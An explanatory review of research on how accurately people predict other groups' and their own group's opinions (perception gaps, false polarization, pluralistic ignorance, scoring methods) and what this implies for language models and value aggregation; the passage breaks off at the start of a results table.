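# How well people predict other groups' views, and what that implies for AI

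## What it means to predict a group's views, and how accuracy is measured

Voters guess what the other party wants, and employees guess what their colleagues think of a new rule. Social scientists call such guesses about other people's opinions second-order beliefs, and call a person's own views on an issue first-order opinions. Researchers can check a second-order belief by asking one group for its opinion, asking other people to predict the result, and comparing the two. Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) did this in *The Perception Gap*, a study for the organisation More in Common, with 2,100 US adults in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Of the Republicans, 85% agreed that properly controlled immigration can be good for America. Democrats guessed, on average, that 52% would. This error of 33 percentage points is a perception gap, the difference between what people believe a group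 thinks and what its members report thinking. Most research on perception gaps comes from US party politics, which may not be typical.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

In a study of this kind, researchers could ask a Democrat four questions. The answer to "What do you think about immigration?" is a first-order opinion. The answers to "What do Democrats think?" and "What do Republicans think?" are second-order beliefs, the first about the in-group (the group a person belongs to) and the second about an out-group (a group the person does not belong to). The answer to "What do Republicans think of Democrats?" is a meta-perception, a belief about how another group sees one's own. Someone can be right on one of these questions and badly wrong on another, so a claim that people "misunderstand each other" means little unless it specifies which question they got wrong.

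Terms vary between papers. The psychology review *False polarization* (Fernbach and Van Boven, 2021) uses "first-order" for beliefs about how someone else feels about an issue and "second-order" for beliefs about how the other side feels about oneself.

Perception gaps also exist on questions unrelated to policy. Oshinski's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* reports that 4% of US Evangelicals say their political party is their most important identity, while non-Evangelicals estimate that 41% do.

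False polarization is the belief that two groups are further apart than they are. Suppose drivers and cyclists on a street disagree about a cycle lane. On a ten-point scale of support, drivers average 4 and cyclists average 7, but most residents guess 2 and 9, so they imagine a gap of 7 points when the real one is 3. Residents who placed both groups 2 points too high would have two perception gaps but no false polarization, because their guesses would still be 3 points apart. Fernbach and Van Boven concede that the name is slightly misleading, since the groups do differ and people are wrong only about the size of the difference. Their review describes a study in which people on each side of the US abortion debate guessed how the other side would judge a set of sympathetic and unsympathetic cases. Participants overestimated how extreme their opponents were. Pro-choice participants also underestimated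 how differently pro-life participants would judge the two kinds of cases.

A meta-perception is a belief, correct or not, about what another group thinks of one's own. For example, night-shift nurses hold one if they believe the day shift thinks they are lazy. Political surveys usually measure meta-perceptions with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), on which respondents estimate how warmly a typical member of the other party would rate the respondents' party.

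Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. For example, a lecturer asks whether anyone is lost. Everyone is, but nobody raises a hand, so each student concludes that the others followed. The students are both the guessers and the people being guessed about, and each discounts their own confusion as evidence of what the others think. The opposite habit, using one's own opinion as evidence of everyone else's, is called social projection. Pluralistic ignorance can also occur in very large groups. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites survey evidence that a large majority of people worldwide would give up a share of their income for climate action, though people believe that only 43% would.

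### The yardstick

A guess about a group's opinions can only be checked against what its members say, whereas a guess about a town's racial make-up can be checked against a census. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022), a review covering 434 measured beliefs from 81 papers, therefore treats the reported opinions of the relevant population as the truth, which in practice means using a survey of the group. Yudkin and colleagues measured both the opinions and the guesses in one survey. Republicans said whether they agreed with seven statements, and Democrats guessed what percentage of Republicans had agreed. Republicans then guessed what percentage of Democrats had agreed with seven different statements.

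Measuring accuracy also requires deciding which members of the group to compare predictions with. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 US visitors to a research website fill in a moral questionnaire, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as a "typical liberal" or "typical conservative" would. They compared the predicted conservative answers with those of four groups of real conservatives: all conservatives in the sample, the most extreme conservatives in the sample, and the same two groups from a nationally representative survey. They used several groups because their volunteers included too many mild conservatives, and because the word "typical" may bring to mind a party-line member of a group more readily than an average one.

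The reliability of an accuracy score also depends on how many people were surveyed. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models against demographic groups with 15 to 350 survey respondents, and resamples the human answers 1,000 times to measure how much each score varies. Even a large survey can mislead if respondents don't answer candidly or the wording of the questions influences their answers.

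### Scoring one number at a time

The seven statements about Republicans are enough to calculate the simplest scores. The last column is the signed error, the guess minus the truth.

| Statement (shortened) | Republicans who agree | Democrats' average guess | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled immigration can be good | 85% | 52% | −33 |
| Racism still exists | 79% | 51% | −28 |
| Many Muslims are good Americans | 70% | 41% | −29 |
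| Sexism still exists | 66% | 47% | −19 |
| Government should do more to keep guns from bad people | 65% | 47% | −18 |
| Donald Trump is a flawed person | 48% | 47% | −1 |
| Concern about climate change is right | 46% | 44% | −2 |

The signed errors average about −19. The negative sign means that Democrats thought Republicans were less moderate than they were. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction, is also about 19 because all the errors are negative.

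The average signed error and the mean absolute error differ in size when some guesses are too high and others too low, which can depend on how the statements are scored. Yudkin and colleagues reversed some of the statements about Democrats so that a higher percentage always meant a more mainstream view. For "The US should have completely open borders", for instance, they compared the share of Democrats who disagreed (71%) with the share Republicans guessed would disagree (38%). Scored this way, Republicans guessed too low on all seven statements, by 27 points on average. If we instead count agreement with each statement as worded, the average signed error shrinks to about +4, because Republicans overestimated Democratic support for open borders and socialism but underestimated Democratic patriotism, and these errors nearly cancel. The mean absolute error is 27 points either way. This doesn't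 show that Republicans guess worse than Democrats, whose error was 19 points, because the two parties answered about different statements, and Yudkin and colleagues warn against the comparison.

Correlation across items measures whether a guesser gives higher numbers to the statements that attract more agreement. It runs from 1 (the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the true figures) through 0 to −1 (exactly backwards). Someone who guessed 20 points too low on everything would still score 1. For the Democrats' guesses in the table above, the correlation is about 0.55. Democrats knew that the immigration and racism statements drew the most agreement, but their guesses spanned only 11 points, while the true figures spanned 39. The correlation for the Republicans' guesses is about 0.76 with the statements reversed and about −0.53 with the statements as worded. These figures are rough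 because there are only seven items, but the change of sign is no accident. As worded, Republicans guessed that more Democrats want a socialist country (63%) than are proud to be American (54%), when the real figures were 38% and 82%. Signed error and correlation can be interpreted only when the direction of every item is stated.

Many studies use rating scales instead of percentages, and the size of a miss on a scale is hard to interpret without knowing how widely people's answers vary. The effect size d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers, usually the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). Graham and colleagues asked people how relevant harm is to judgements of right and wrong. People answering as a typical conservative averaged 2.46 on a six-point scale, and actual conservatives averaged 3.43. The standard deviations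 were 1.11 and 0.95, so the miss of 0.97 points gives a d of about −0.94, nearly one standard deviation. The paper reports −1.24, which matches a standard conversion from its t statistic. That conversion can give a different result from dividing by the spread when the two samples differ in size, so values of d from different papers are not always comparable. Bursztyn and Yang needed one rule for guesses about percentages, averages and yes-or-no facts, so they counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth.

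Averaging over people can hide errors just as averaging over statements can. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) measured meta-perceptions on the 0–100 thermometer before and after the 2020 US election. Each score was the other party's real rating minus the respondent's guess, so a guess of 5 when the real rating was 20 gave 15 points of imagined dislike. Before the election, the average score did not differ detectably from zero, so partisans appeared accurate on average. But 59% of the responses were too negative, and a smaller number of overly positive ones offset them.

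### Scoring the whole spread of opinion

Members of a group can also disagree with each other, and a single percentage or average cannot show how much. If a group's answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) split 10/20/40/20/10 percent, someone who guesses that everyone picks 3 gets the average right but misses that 60 percent picked another answer.

| Answer | Group | Guess | Group, running total | Guess, running total | Difference |
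|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 100% | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The group's average is exactly 3, so the error in the average is zero. Scoring only the most popular answer would also give full marks, since that is 3 too. But the guesser has missed the 60% of the group who chose something else.

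The Wasserstein distance picks this up. It is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution of answers into the other, counting each share of people times the number of steps it moves. To get from the guess to the truth, 20% of the people must move one step down and 20% one step up, then 10% two steps down and 10% two steps up: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 scale points. Adding up the differences between the running totals gives the same result:

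$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |F(k) - G(k)| = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8$$

where $F(k)$ and $G(k)$ are the shares of the group and of the guess at answer $k$ or below. A guesser who knew nothing and spread people evenly, 20% to each answer, would score 0.4, half the distance. Studies of language models often include a know-nothing benchmark of this sort. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), for example, compares its models with random answers.

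This score is preferable to one that only counts mismatched percentages because it takes account of the steps between answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a population that unanimously answers "A great deal". A prediction of "A fair amount" is close and "Not at all" is far off, but a score that ignores the order of the answers rates them equally wrong. The paper also converts the distance into an "alignment" score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the largest possible distance (here 4) and subtracting the result from 1. The midpoint guess would get 0.8, which seems fairly high for a guess that predicts no disagreement.

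A weakness of the method is that someone must assign numbers to the answers. Santurkar and colleagues number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, leave out refusals, and place a final answer such as "Neither" at the middle of the rest. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) urges caution about such numbering because real answer options need not be evenly spaced.

The midpoint guesser is an exaggeration, but real people also underestimate how much views vary within a group. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes* (Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, 2024), participants placed 20 tokens along an 11-point scale, one for each of 20 imagined Democrats or Republicans, to predict their attitudes on abortion, border control or guns. They understated the standard deviation of each party's attitudes by more than half, including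 their own party's. Their errors about the average partisan did not consistently run in one direction. Models can also understate variation. In one comparison in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 37% of the human respondents chose 10 on a ten-point scale and the rest spread widely, while 90% of the model's answers were 5.

### Language models and value aggregation

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of human writing, which produces a "base" model. They then train it to behave as an assistant, largely through preference training, which adjusts the model towards outputs that human or AI raters prefer. Either stage could pass on beliefs about groups. The writing includes what Republicans say about themselves and what Democrats say about Republicans, and raters have their own sense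 of what a good answer looks like.

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person of a given description. Santurkar and colleagues tried three versions: an earlier survey answer that gives the person's party, a short biographical reply in free text, and an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls this task emulation and separates it from estimation, in which the model predicts what share of a group will choose each answer. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. Studies of people have used both tasks. The participants who filled in a questionnaire as a typical conservative were emulating, and the Democrats who guessed what percentage of Republicans held a view were estimating.

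Value aggregation means combining many people's opinions or values into one rule, decision or model behaviour. An election does this, as does a developer who surveys the public on how an assistant should handle questions about abortion and writes one policy from the replies. The inputs can be people's own reports of their views or someone else's estimate of those views, and a perception gap in the estimate can carry over into the policy.

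This raises the question of whether language models, which learn from human writing, repeat human errors about groups. Early results are mixed. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that second-order beliefs produce a different kind of stereotyping in models than in people, so a model might avoid the human errors but make different ones. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested models against survey data from 125 countries and reached the more favourable conclusion stated in its title. A second question is whether errors about groups, by people or models, limit value aggregation, meaning how faithfully a system can reflect many people's values when it works from beliefs about those people instead of their own answers.

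## How far people misjudge opposing groups

People's guesses about other groups are usually far off. The broadest evidence comes from a review by Bursztyn and Yang, which pools just over a million observations from studies run outside the laboratory. The review covers 434 beliefs, many of them about politics, such as what Democrats think Republicans want. Others include Uruguayan taxpayers' guesses about how many of their compatriots evade tax and Europeans' guesses about how many immigrants live in their country.

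Bursztyn and Yang count a guess as correct if it falls within half a standard deviation of the truth, which is fairly lenient. On the question about harm in Graham and colleagues' moral questionnaire, any guess at the conservatives' average between about 2.95 and 3.91 would pass, a range of roughly a fifth of the scale. Even so, only 20% of the beliefs were guessed correctly by more than half of the respondents, and more than 30% were guessed wrongly by over three-quarters. The test is easiest to pass when the group's members differ most from one another. Incomes, for example, vary so much that nearly everyone passes on a few questions about them.

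Bursztyn and Yang describe four patterns:

- Errors are widespread. They appear across politics, economics and social life, and they are about as common when researchers pay for accurate answers as when they don't.
- Errors lean in one direction. Random mistakes would put about as many people above the truth as below it, but Bursztyn and Yang found such a balance only about a tenth of the time. In the United States, more than 11 people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it. In Europe the ratio is 3 to 1.
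- People judge their own group better. On more than half of the questions that researchers asked about both groups, more respondents were right about the in-group. Guesses about the in-group were also less scattered.
- Guesses go along with the guesser's own opinions. People who hold a view tend to think that their own group shares it and that the out-group doesn't.

The in-group comparison comes from only eight papers, and five of those asked Democrats and Republicans about each other. Much of the rest of the review also concerns American partisans, with 40 of the beliefs coming from Graham and colleagues' study and 60 from another study of US liberals and conservatives. Bursztyn and Yang didn't search specifically for papers about misperception, but they accept that published papers may over-represent topics that people misjudge. The 20% figure therefore describes only the questions that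 researchers chose to ask, and people could be better at guessing views that haven't been studied.

### Policy positions

The longest record of guesses about policy views comes from the American National Election Study, a nationally representative survey. It asks people to place themselves, the Democratic party and the Republican party on seven-point scales, such as one from cutting government services to save money to providing many more services at greater cost. *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 20,000 responses on ten issues, collected between 1970 and 2008. The perceived gap between the parties was typically about twice the real gap between Democratic and Republican respondents. Both gaps nearly doubled over the period, so people kept exaggerating by a similar proportion.

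The survey's wording leaves some doubt about this result. Respondents estimated the positions of "the Democratic party" and "the Republican party", but Westfall and colleagues compared the answers with the views of ordinary supporters. A respondent thinking of members of Congress could have judged them correctly and still been counted as exaggerating.

The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra avoided this problem by asking 510 randomly selected Americans about typical supporters of each party. Democrats placed themselves at about 3.4 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and Republicans placed themselves at 4.5, according to Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization*. Respondents guessed 2.9 and 5.1, which again made the gap about twice its real size (2.2 points instead of 1.1). Most of the error was about the other party. Democrats placed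 Republicans nearly a point too far to the right but fellow Democrats only slightly too far to the left. However, when researchers used a different method and had people place tokens along a scale, they found no consistent exaggeration of the average partisan's position.

Surveys that ask for percentages also find large errors. In More in Common's 2019 survey, Yudkin and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans thought almost twice as many of their opponents held "extreme" views as actually did. For *Through the ideology of the beholder* (2022), Homola, Rogowski and colleagues asked 1,301 Americans in March 2014 for their own views on ten statements. Two months later, the same people guessed how many supporters of each party agreed with each statement. The delay made them less likely to base their guesses on their own earlier answers. 19% of Democrats wanted to raise everyone's taxes,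 but the most common guess among Republicans was over 80%.

Homola and colleagues took their statements from what politicians and the media say about each party. One was that everyone should drive an electric car. Few people in either party agreed with some of these statements. When a view is rare, most wrong guesses will be too high, because there is little room to guess too low. Wrong guesses about views that nearly everyone holds, which More in Common has often asked about, will mostly be too low. The table below combines More in Common's 2022 figures on American history, which Oshinski reports, with figures from The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party “the Enemy”?*, whose author sits on More in Common's global board. The free speech question dates from June 2025 and the united country question from January 2025.

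| View | Group | Members who hold it | Other party's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of speech is unconditional | Republicans | 85% | 57% |
| Freedom of speech is unconditional | Democrats | 89% | 52% |
| It is important to respect people you disagree with | Republicans | 85% | 39% |
| It is important to respect people you disagree with | Democrats | 80% | 36% |
| Want a "united" country in ten years | Republicans | 47% | 13% |
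| Want a "united" country in ten years | Democrats | 44% | 14% |
| Americans should learn from their past | Republicans | 93% | 35% |
| Students should learn how the founding documents advanced freedom | Democrats | 92% | 45% |

These gaps run from 28 to 58 percentage points, well above the averages of 19 and 27 points in the 2019 survey. But these statements are different, and nearly everyone agreed with most of them, so the larger gaps don't show that Americans have become worse at guessing. The question about a united country is a fairer test, because fewer than half of each party chose that answer and people could easily have guessed too high. They still guessed at least 30 points too low.

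People can also misjudge which issues their opponents care about most. In More in Common's 2024 survey, inflation was the top priority for both parties, but many Americans thought Democrats cared most about abortion and transgender policy and Republicans cared most about immigration.

### Who belongs to each party

People misjudge who the other party's supporters are, as well as what they think. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov in March 2015. Respondents estimated what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups commonly linked with that party. Ahler and Sood took the true figures from two large 2012 surveys.

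| Group | True share | Democrats' average guess | Republicans' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 23.9% | 39.4% | 46.4% |
| Democrats who are union members | 10.5% | 36.8% | 43.5% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
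| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 43.7% | 43.2% |
| Republicans who are Southern | 35.7% | 44.4% | 39.7% |
| Republicans who are 65 or older | 21.3% | 44.2% | 38.3% |

The average guess is too high for all eight groups. Ahler and Sood put the overall overestimate at 342%, but much of that comes from one item. Only 2.2% of Republicans earn over $250,000, and the average guess was about 17 times as high. Without that item, the overestimate falls to about 157%. In percentage points, the average error across all eight groups is about 20, which is less dramatic but still large.

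Most of the error in the table comes from a stereotype that both parties believe. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were about 29 points too high on average, and Democrats' guesses about themselves were 20 points too high. For the Republican groups, Democrats' guesses were 21 points too high and Republicans' were 15. Being an outsider therefore adds between 5 and 9 points to the error.

### Moral values and blatant wrongs

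People generally know which moral values liberals and conservatives each care about more, but they exaggerate the differences. In the study by Graham and colleagues, participants correctly expected liberals to care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives to care more about loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers disgust and spiritual concerns. Averaged over ten measures, two for each value, liberals and conservatives differed by about 0.7 points on a six-point scale, while participants expected a difference of about 1.3. Even people who described themselves as extremely liberal or extremely conservative differed by only about 1.0.

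Liberals, who made up more than half of the sample, account for much of this. They expected a difference of 1.6 points on average, compared with 1.1 for conservatives and 1.0 for moderates. Their biggest mistake was to underestimate how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. Conservatives expected the two sides' ratings of the relevance of harm to differ by 0.58 points, and the real difference was 0.57. For the relevance of purity, the real difference was 0.69, but conservatives expected 1.53 and liberals expected 1.39. All the participants were visitors to a research website, and Graham and colleagues suggest that conservatives in such a sample might know more liberals than most conservatives do. If so, the study would overstate how well conservatives in general understand liberals.

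People can misjudge how much their opponents value loyalty and still think them decent, but some also believe their opponents accept serious moral wrongs. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) asked about acts that almost everyone condemns, including homicide, child pornography and, as the mildest example, cheating on a spouse. In a sample of 346 Americans, about 9% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans called cheating on a spouse acceptable, but 38% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans thought the average member of the other party would.

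Puryear and colleagues then asked 700 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to estimate what percentage of each party approved of such acts. On average, they guessed 22.8% for the opposing party and 13.2% for their own. Offering half of the participants a 50-cent bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to their guesses.

Dislike of opponents can't explain the whole error. The 346 people in the smaller survey condemned an average of 6.6 of the seven acts, so they accepted about 6%. If the 700 participants had similar views, their guess of 13% for their own side was already about twice the true figure. Only the remaining 10 points or so of the error are specific to opponents.

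Puryear and colleagues also looked for this kind of accusation by counting words such as "pedophile", "thief" and "murderer" in 5.9 million tweets that 5,806 politically active users posted between 2013 and 2021. In 2013 these words were no more common in tweets about political targets than in tweets about celebrities, but they later became more common in the political ones. Still, only a modest share of political tweets contained them, and a word count can't show whether the users believed what they wrote.

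### How the other side sees us

Partisans often think the other party dislikes them more than it does. For *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (2020), Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed another 2,707 over time. They measured prejudice and dehumanization (seeing others as less than fully human). Democrats and Republicans were about equally hostile to each other, but each party thought the other's hostility was roughly twice as strong as it was. At least 70% of each party made this mistake, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*.

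This finding only partly conflicts with the pre-election survey by Lees and colleagues, in which errors about dislike averaged out to about zero. Most responses in that survey were also too negative, but not by enough to shift the average away from zero, as they did in the other study.

People are also too pessimistic about how others will react to something their group does. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (2020), Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in total. When the two groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating, participants consistently expected the out-group to react more negatively than it did. They made the same error about groups whose identity the researchers had hidden, and even about other members of their own group. This suggests that a competitive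 setting can produce the error without stereotypes of Democrats or Republicans.

### Other countries and other divisions

The best evidence from outside the United States is on how groups think others see them. *The general fault in our fault lines* (Ruggeri et al., 2021) repeated two of Lees and Cikara's experiments with 10,207 participants in 26 countries, using political divisions that mattered locally. Beliefs about the other side were again too negative, and the researchers concluded that the result generalizes broadly. They didn't test whether people in those countries also exaggerate their opponents' policy positions or misjudge who supports them.

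Similar errors occur between groups that aren't political parties. For example, non-Evangelicals overestimate tenfold how many Evangelicals put party first. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in which the vast majority of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence, but each group thought the other was significantly less opposed to it.

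People don't exaggerate every group difference. Graham and colleagues cite a 1995 review by Clark McCauley, which found only weak evidence that people generally exaggerate differences between racial, gender and occupational groups. In one study they mention, White students were broadly accurate about Black students and somewhat underestimated how much the two groups differed. People may hold back on questions about race because they don't want to seem prejudiced, whereas many are happy to criticize the other party. Results from party politics may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge groups that are less acceptable to criticize.

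### Who makes the largest errors

Strong partisans make larger errors than people who care less about politics. Westfall and colleagues found that the perceived gap between the parties was larger for people with stronger party loyalty and, separately, for people with more extreme views. People with extreme views on their own party's side saw the widest gap. A habit of choosing answers near the ends of the scale can't fully explain the link with extreme views, because the same person saw a larger gap on the issues where their own views were more extreme. The people who saw the most polarization were also more likely to vote, donate and try to persuade others. Homola and colleagues found that the most liberal Democrats and the most conservative Republicans had the most exaggerated ideas about the other party.

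Following the news doesn't seem to help. In More in Common's 2019 survey, people who followed it "most of the time" had errors nearly three times as large as people who did so "only now and then". ABC, NBC and CBS were the only news sources whose audiences had smaller errors. People who posted about politics on social media had an average error of 29 points, compared with 18 for those who didn't. Ahler and Sood also found that people more interested in political news gave more stereotyped estimates for seven of their eight groups. The exception was high-earning Republicans, perhaps because the media often mentioned "the 1%" at the time.

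More in Common's least engaged group was three times as accurate as its most committed liberals and conservatives, but this may not mean that people who ignore politics understand their opponents best. People can do fairly well on More in Common's questions by guessing near the middle. Someone who answered 50% to all seven of the 2019 statements about Republicans would have been off by 17 points on average, slightly less than the 19-point error in the Democrats' average guesses. Such caution could explain some of the disengaged group's apparent accuracy, but not all of it, because always guessing 50% wouldn't be accurate enough.

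The evidence on education is mixed. Yudkin and colleagues found that Democrats with a postgraduate degree made errors three times as large as those made by Democrats who hadn't finished high school. Among Republicans, more education made no difference. Ahler and Sood found only a weak relationship between education and beliefs about who belongs to each party. The studies asked about different things, so education could matter more for guesses about opinions than about party membership.

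The studies also disagree on whether one party misjudges the other more. Liberals made the largest errors about moral values in Graham and colleagues' study, but Westfall and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in both parties across four decades of survey data. In Ahler and Sood's survey, Republicans' estimates of the other party were off by more percentage points than Democrats' were. But each party judged a different set of groups, so the difference could come from the questions.

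## How groups misjudge their own members

People usually judge their own group more accurately than an opposing one, but they still make large mistakes about it. When most members make the same mistake, which is called pluralistic ignorance, the group can keep following a rule long after most members have stopped believing in it.

### How conformity hides private opinion

Suppose the staff of an office stay until seven every evening. Most privately think this is pointless, but each worries that leaving at five would look lazy. At half past six, each sees a full office and concludes that the others don't mind staying. Leaving now looks even riskier, so someone who used to go at five starts staying too. Each person knows that they are staying out of caution, but takes everyone else's presence as a sign that the others want to stay.

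*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) distinguishes small groups, whose members can watch each other, from large ones, whose members mostly can't. In a small group, people misread what they see. Bystanders at an emergency may each be alarmed but look calm, so each decides that the others see no need to help. In a large group, people have to judge from the members they happen to hear, who are often the most committed. Studies of prisons found that guards and inmates both thought their peers were more hostile to the other side than they were. The hardliners in each group tended to see themselves as its spokesmen.

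A small example shows how large the error can get. Only 20 people in a town of 100 sincerely support a norm. Of the 80 who privately disagree, 80% (64 people) speak in its favour anyway, and the other 16 say what they think. Anyone listening hears 84 people in favour and 16 against. In general,

$$P = s + (1 - s)f$$

where $s$ is the share who sincerely support the norm, $f$ is the share of private dissenters who speak in its favour, and $P$ is the support that observers see. If half of the 16 open dissenters now decide that they are hopelessly outnumbered and join in, visible support rises to 92%, although nobody has changed their mind.

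A listener who hears 84% support can't work out true support without knowing how many dissenters are pretending to agree. If none are pretending, true support is 84%. If half are, it is 68%, and if 80% are, it is 20%. Silence distorts apparent support less than pretence does. If the 64 pretenders had said nothing, listeners would have heard 20 people for the norm and 16 against, or 56% support, and they might have noticed how few people were talking.

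Any record of public speech has the same problem. The town's newspaper, petitions and meeting minutes would all show about 84% support, and collecting more of them would only make the wrong figure more precise. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that a robot that learned norms from what people openly say or do would follow some that many of those people would like to abandon. The text that language models learn from should be distorted in the same way, except where people wrote anonymously or the text reports confidential surveys.

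### From fraternities to preference falsification

The US social psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality" in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University, where most White fraternity members told him they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. As Miller explains, the members open to change were the majority but thought they were the minority.

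In 1975 the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found the same pattern on a national scale, with most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimating how many other whites supported racial segregation. People who no longer wanted segregation could therefore go along with it because they thought their neighbours wanted it. Researchers have since found many cases in which a group's members were slow to notice that views within the group had changed, but people don't always overestimate support for traditional views. In a 1972 study at Vassar College, which then had a liberal reputation, students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The researcher put this down to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff.

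In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran focused on the people who give the false impression. He used the term preference falsification for what people do when social pressure leads them to express preferences they don't hold. Unlike someone who keeps quiet, someone who pretends to support import quotas has to offer reasons for them, so listeners are misled about the arguments as well as about public opinion. Kuran used the idea to explain how unpopular communist governments in Eastern Europe survived for so long and then collapsed so quickly.

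Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification often occur together, but either can occur alone. The bystanders at the emergency misjudge one another, but none of them is lying. If everyone in a country pretends to admire its leader and knows that the others are pretending too, they are falsifying their preferences without misjudging anyone else's.

### Student drinking

In the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance on campus, published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton University students to rate, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students typically rated themselves as less comfortable than they thought the average student was. Some must have been right, but a representative sample of students can't be less comfortable, on average, than the average student.

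Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, describe a similar result from 1986. Almost two-thirds of students chose as their own view the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with work or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements as their own view, but over 60% chose one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

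Prentice and Miller also found that the error could change students' real opinions. Over time, men's attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student. Men and women who thought they were out of step with their peers also showed signs of alienation from the university.

If students drink partly because they misjudge each other, telling them so should reduce their drinking. Schroeder and Prentice tested this with 452 new Princeton students, who met in their residential groups. Some groups discussed how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, and others discussed how to make responsible decisions as an individual. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misjudgment reported 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the other students.

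This result is weaker than it looks. Only 143 of the 452 students completed the follow-up, and the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). The researchers also assigned whole residential groups to a discussion but analysed the students as individuals. Students who live together may have similar drinking habits, so 143 of them provide less evidence than 143 strangers would.

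The explanation is uncertain too. By the follow-up, students' estimates of the average student's comfort had moved closer to their own ratings, but this happened equally after both kinds of discussion. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that learning about the misperception made students feel less obliged to follow the norm, rather than changing what they thought it was.

Their figures also fit poorly with the usual account, in which the error starts when people watch others conform. The students had only just arrived at Princeton when they first rated themselves at 6.98 and the average student at 7.76. They had had little time to watch their classmates, so they probably brought some of the error with them, perhaps from what they had heard about college life. The men also did not repeat the earlier pattern of moving towards the supposed norm. Their own average barely changed (7.15 to 7.05), while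 their estimate of the average student fell from 7.87 to 7.12.

Students also misjudge how much their peers drink, as distinct from how much their peers approve of drinking. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* cites a nationwide US study in which 71% of students overestimated their peers' drinking, and Nordic research that found the same tendency among young men as early as 1963.

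### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

The strongest evidence that correcting this kind of error can change behaviour comes from an experiment in Riyadh. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions of about 30 people from the same area. The men said anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, but 87% had agreed, and 72% of the men guessed too low. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his session.

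The men's own opinions also affected their guesses. Supporters guessed that about 19 of the 29 other men were supporters, and opponents guessed about 13. Both guesses were too low, so pluralistic ignorance and social projection can occur in the same group.

Saudi men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers, even in an anonymous survey. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 men. They asked some of the men directly and used a list experiment with the others, who reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Some lists included the sensitive statement, so the researchers could estimate support for it by comparing average counts, without learning any one man's answer. The list experiment gave 80% support and the direct question gave 82%, so pretence doesn't explain the result.

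In the Riyadh sessions, the researchers showed half the men the true level of agreement in their session. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned them to ask what had happened since, and could analyze 381 of the answers.

| Outcome | Men who saw nothing | Men who saw the true figure |
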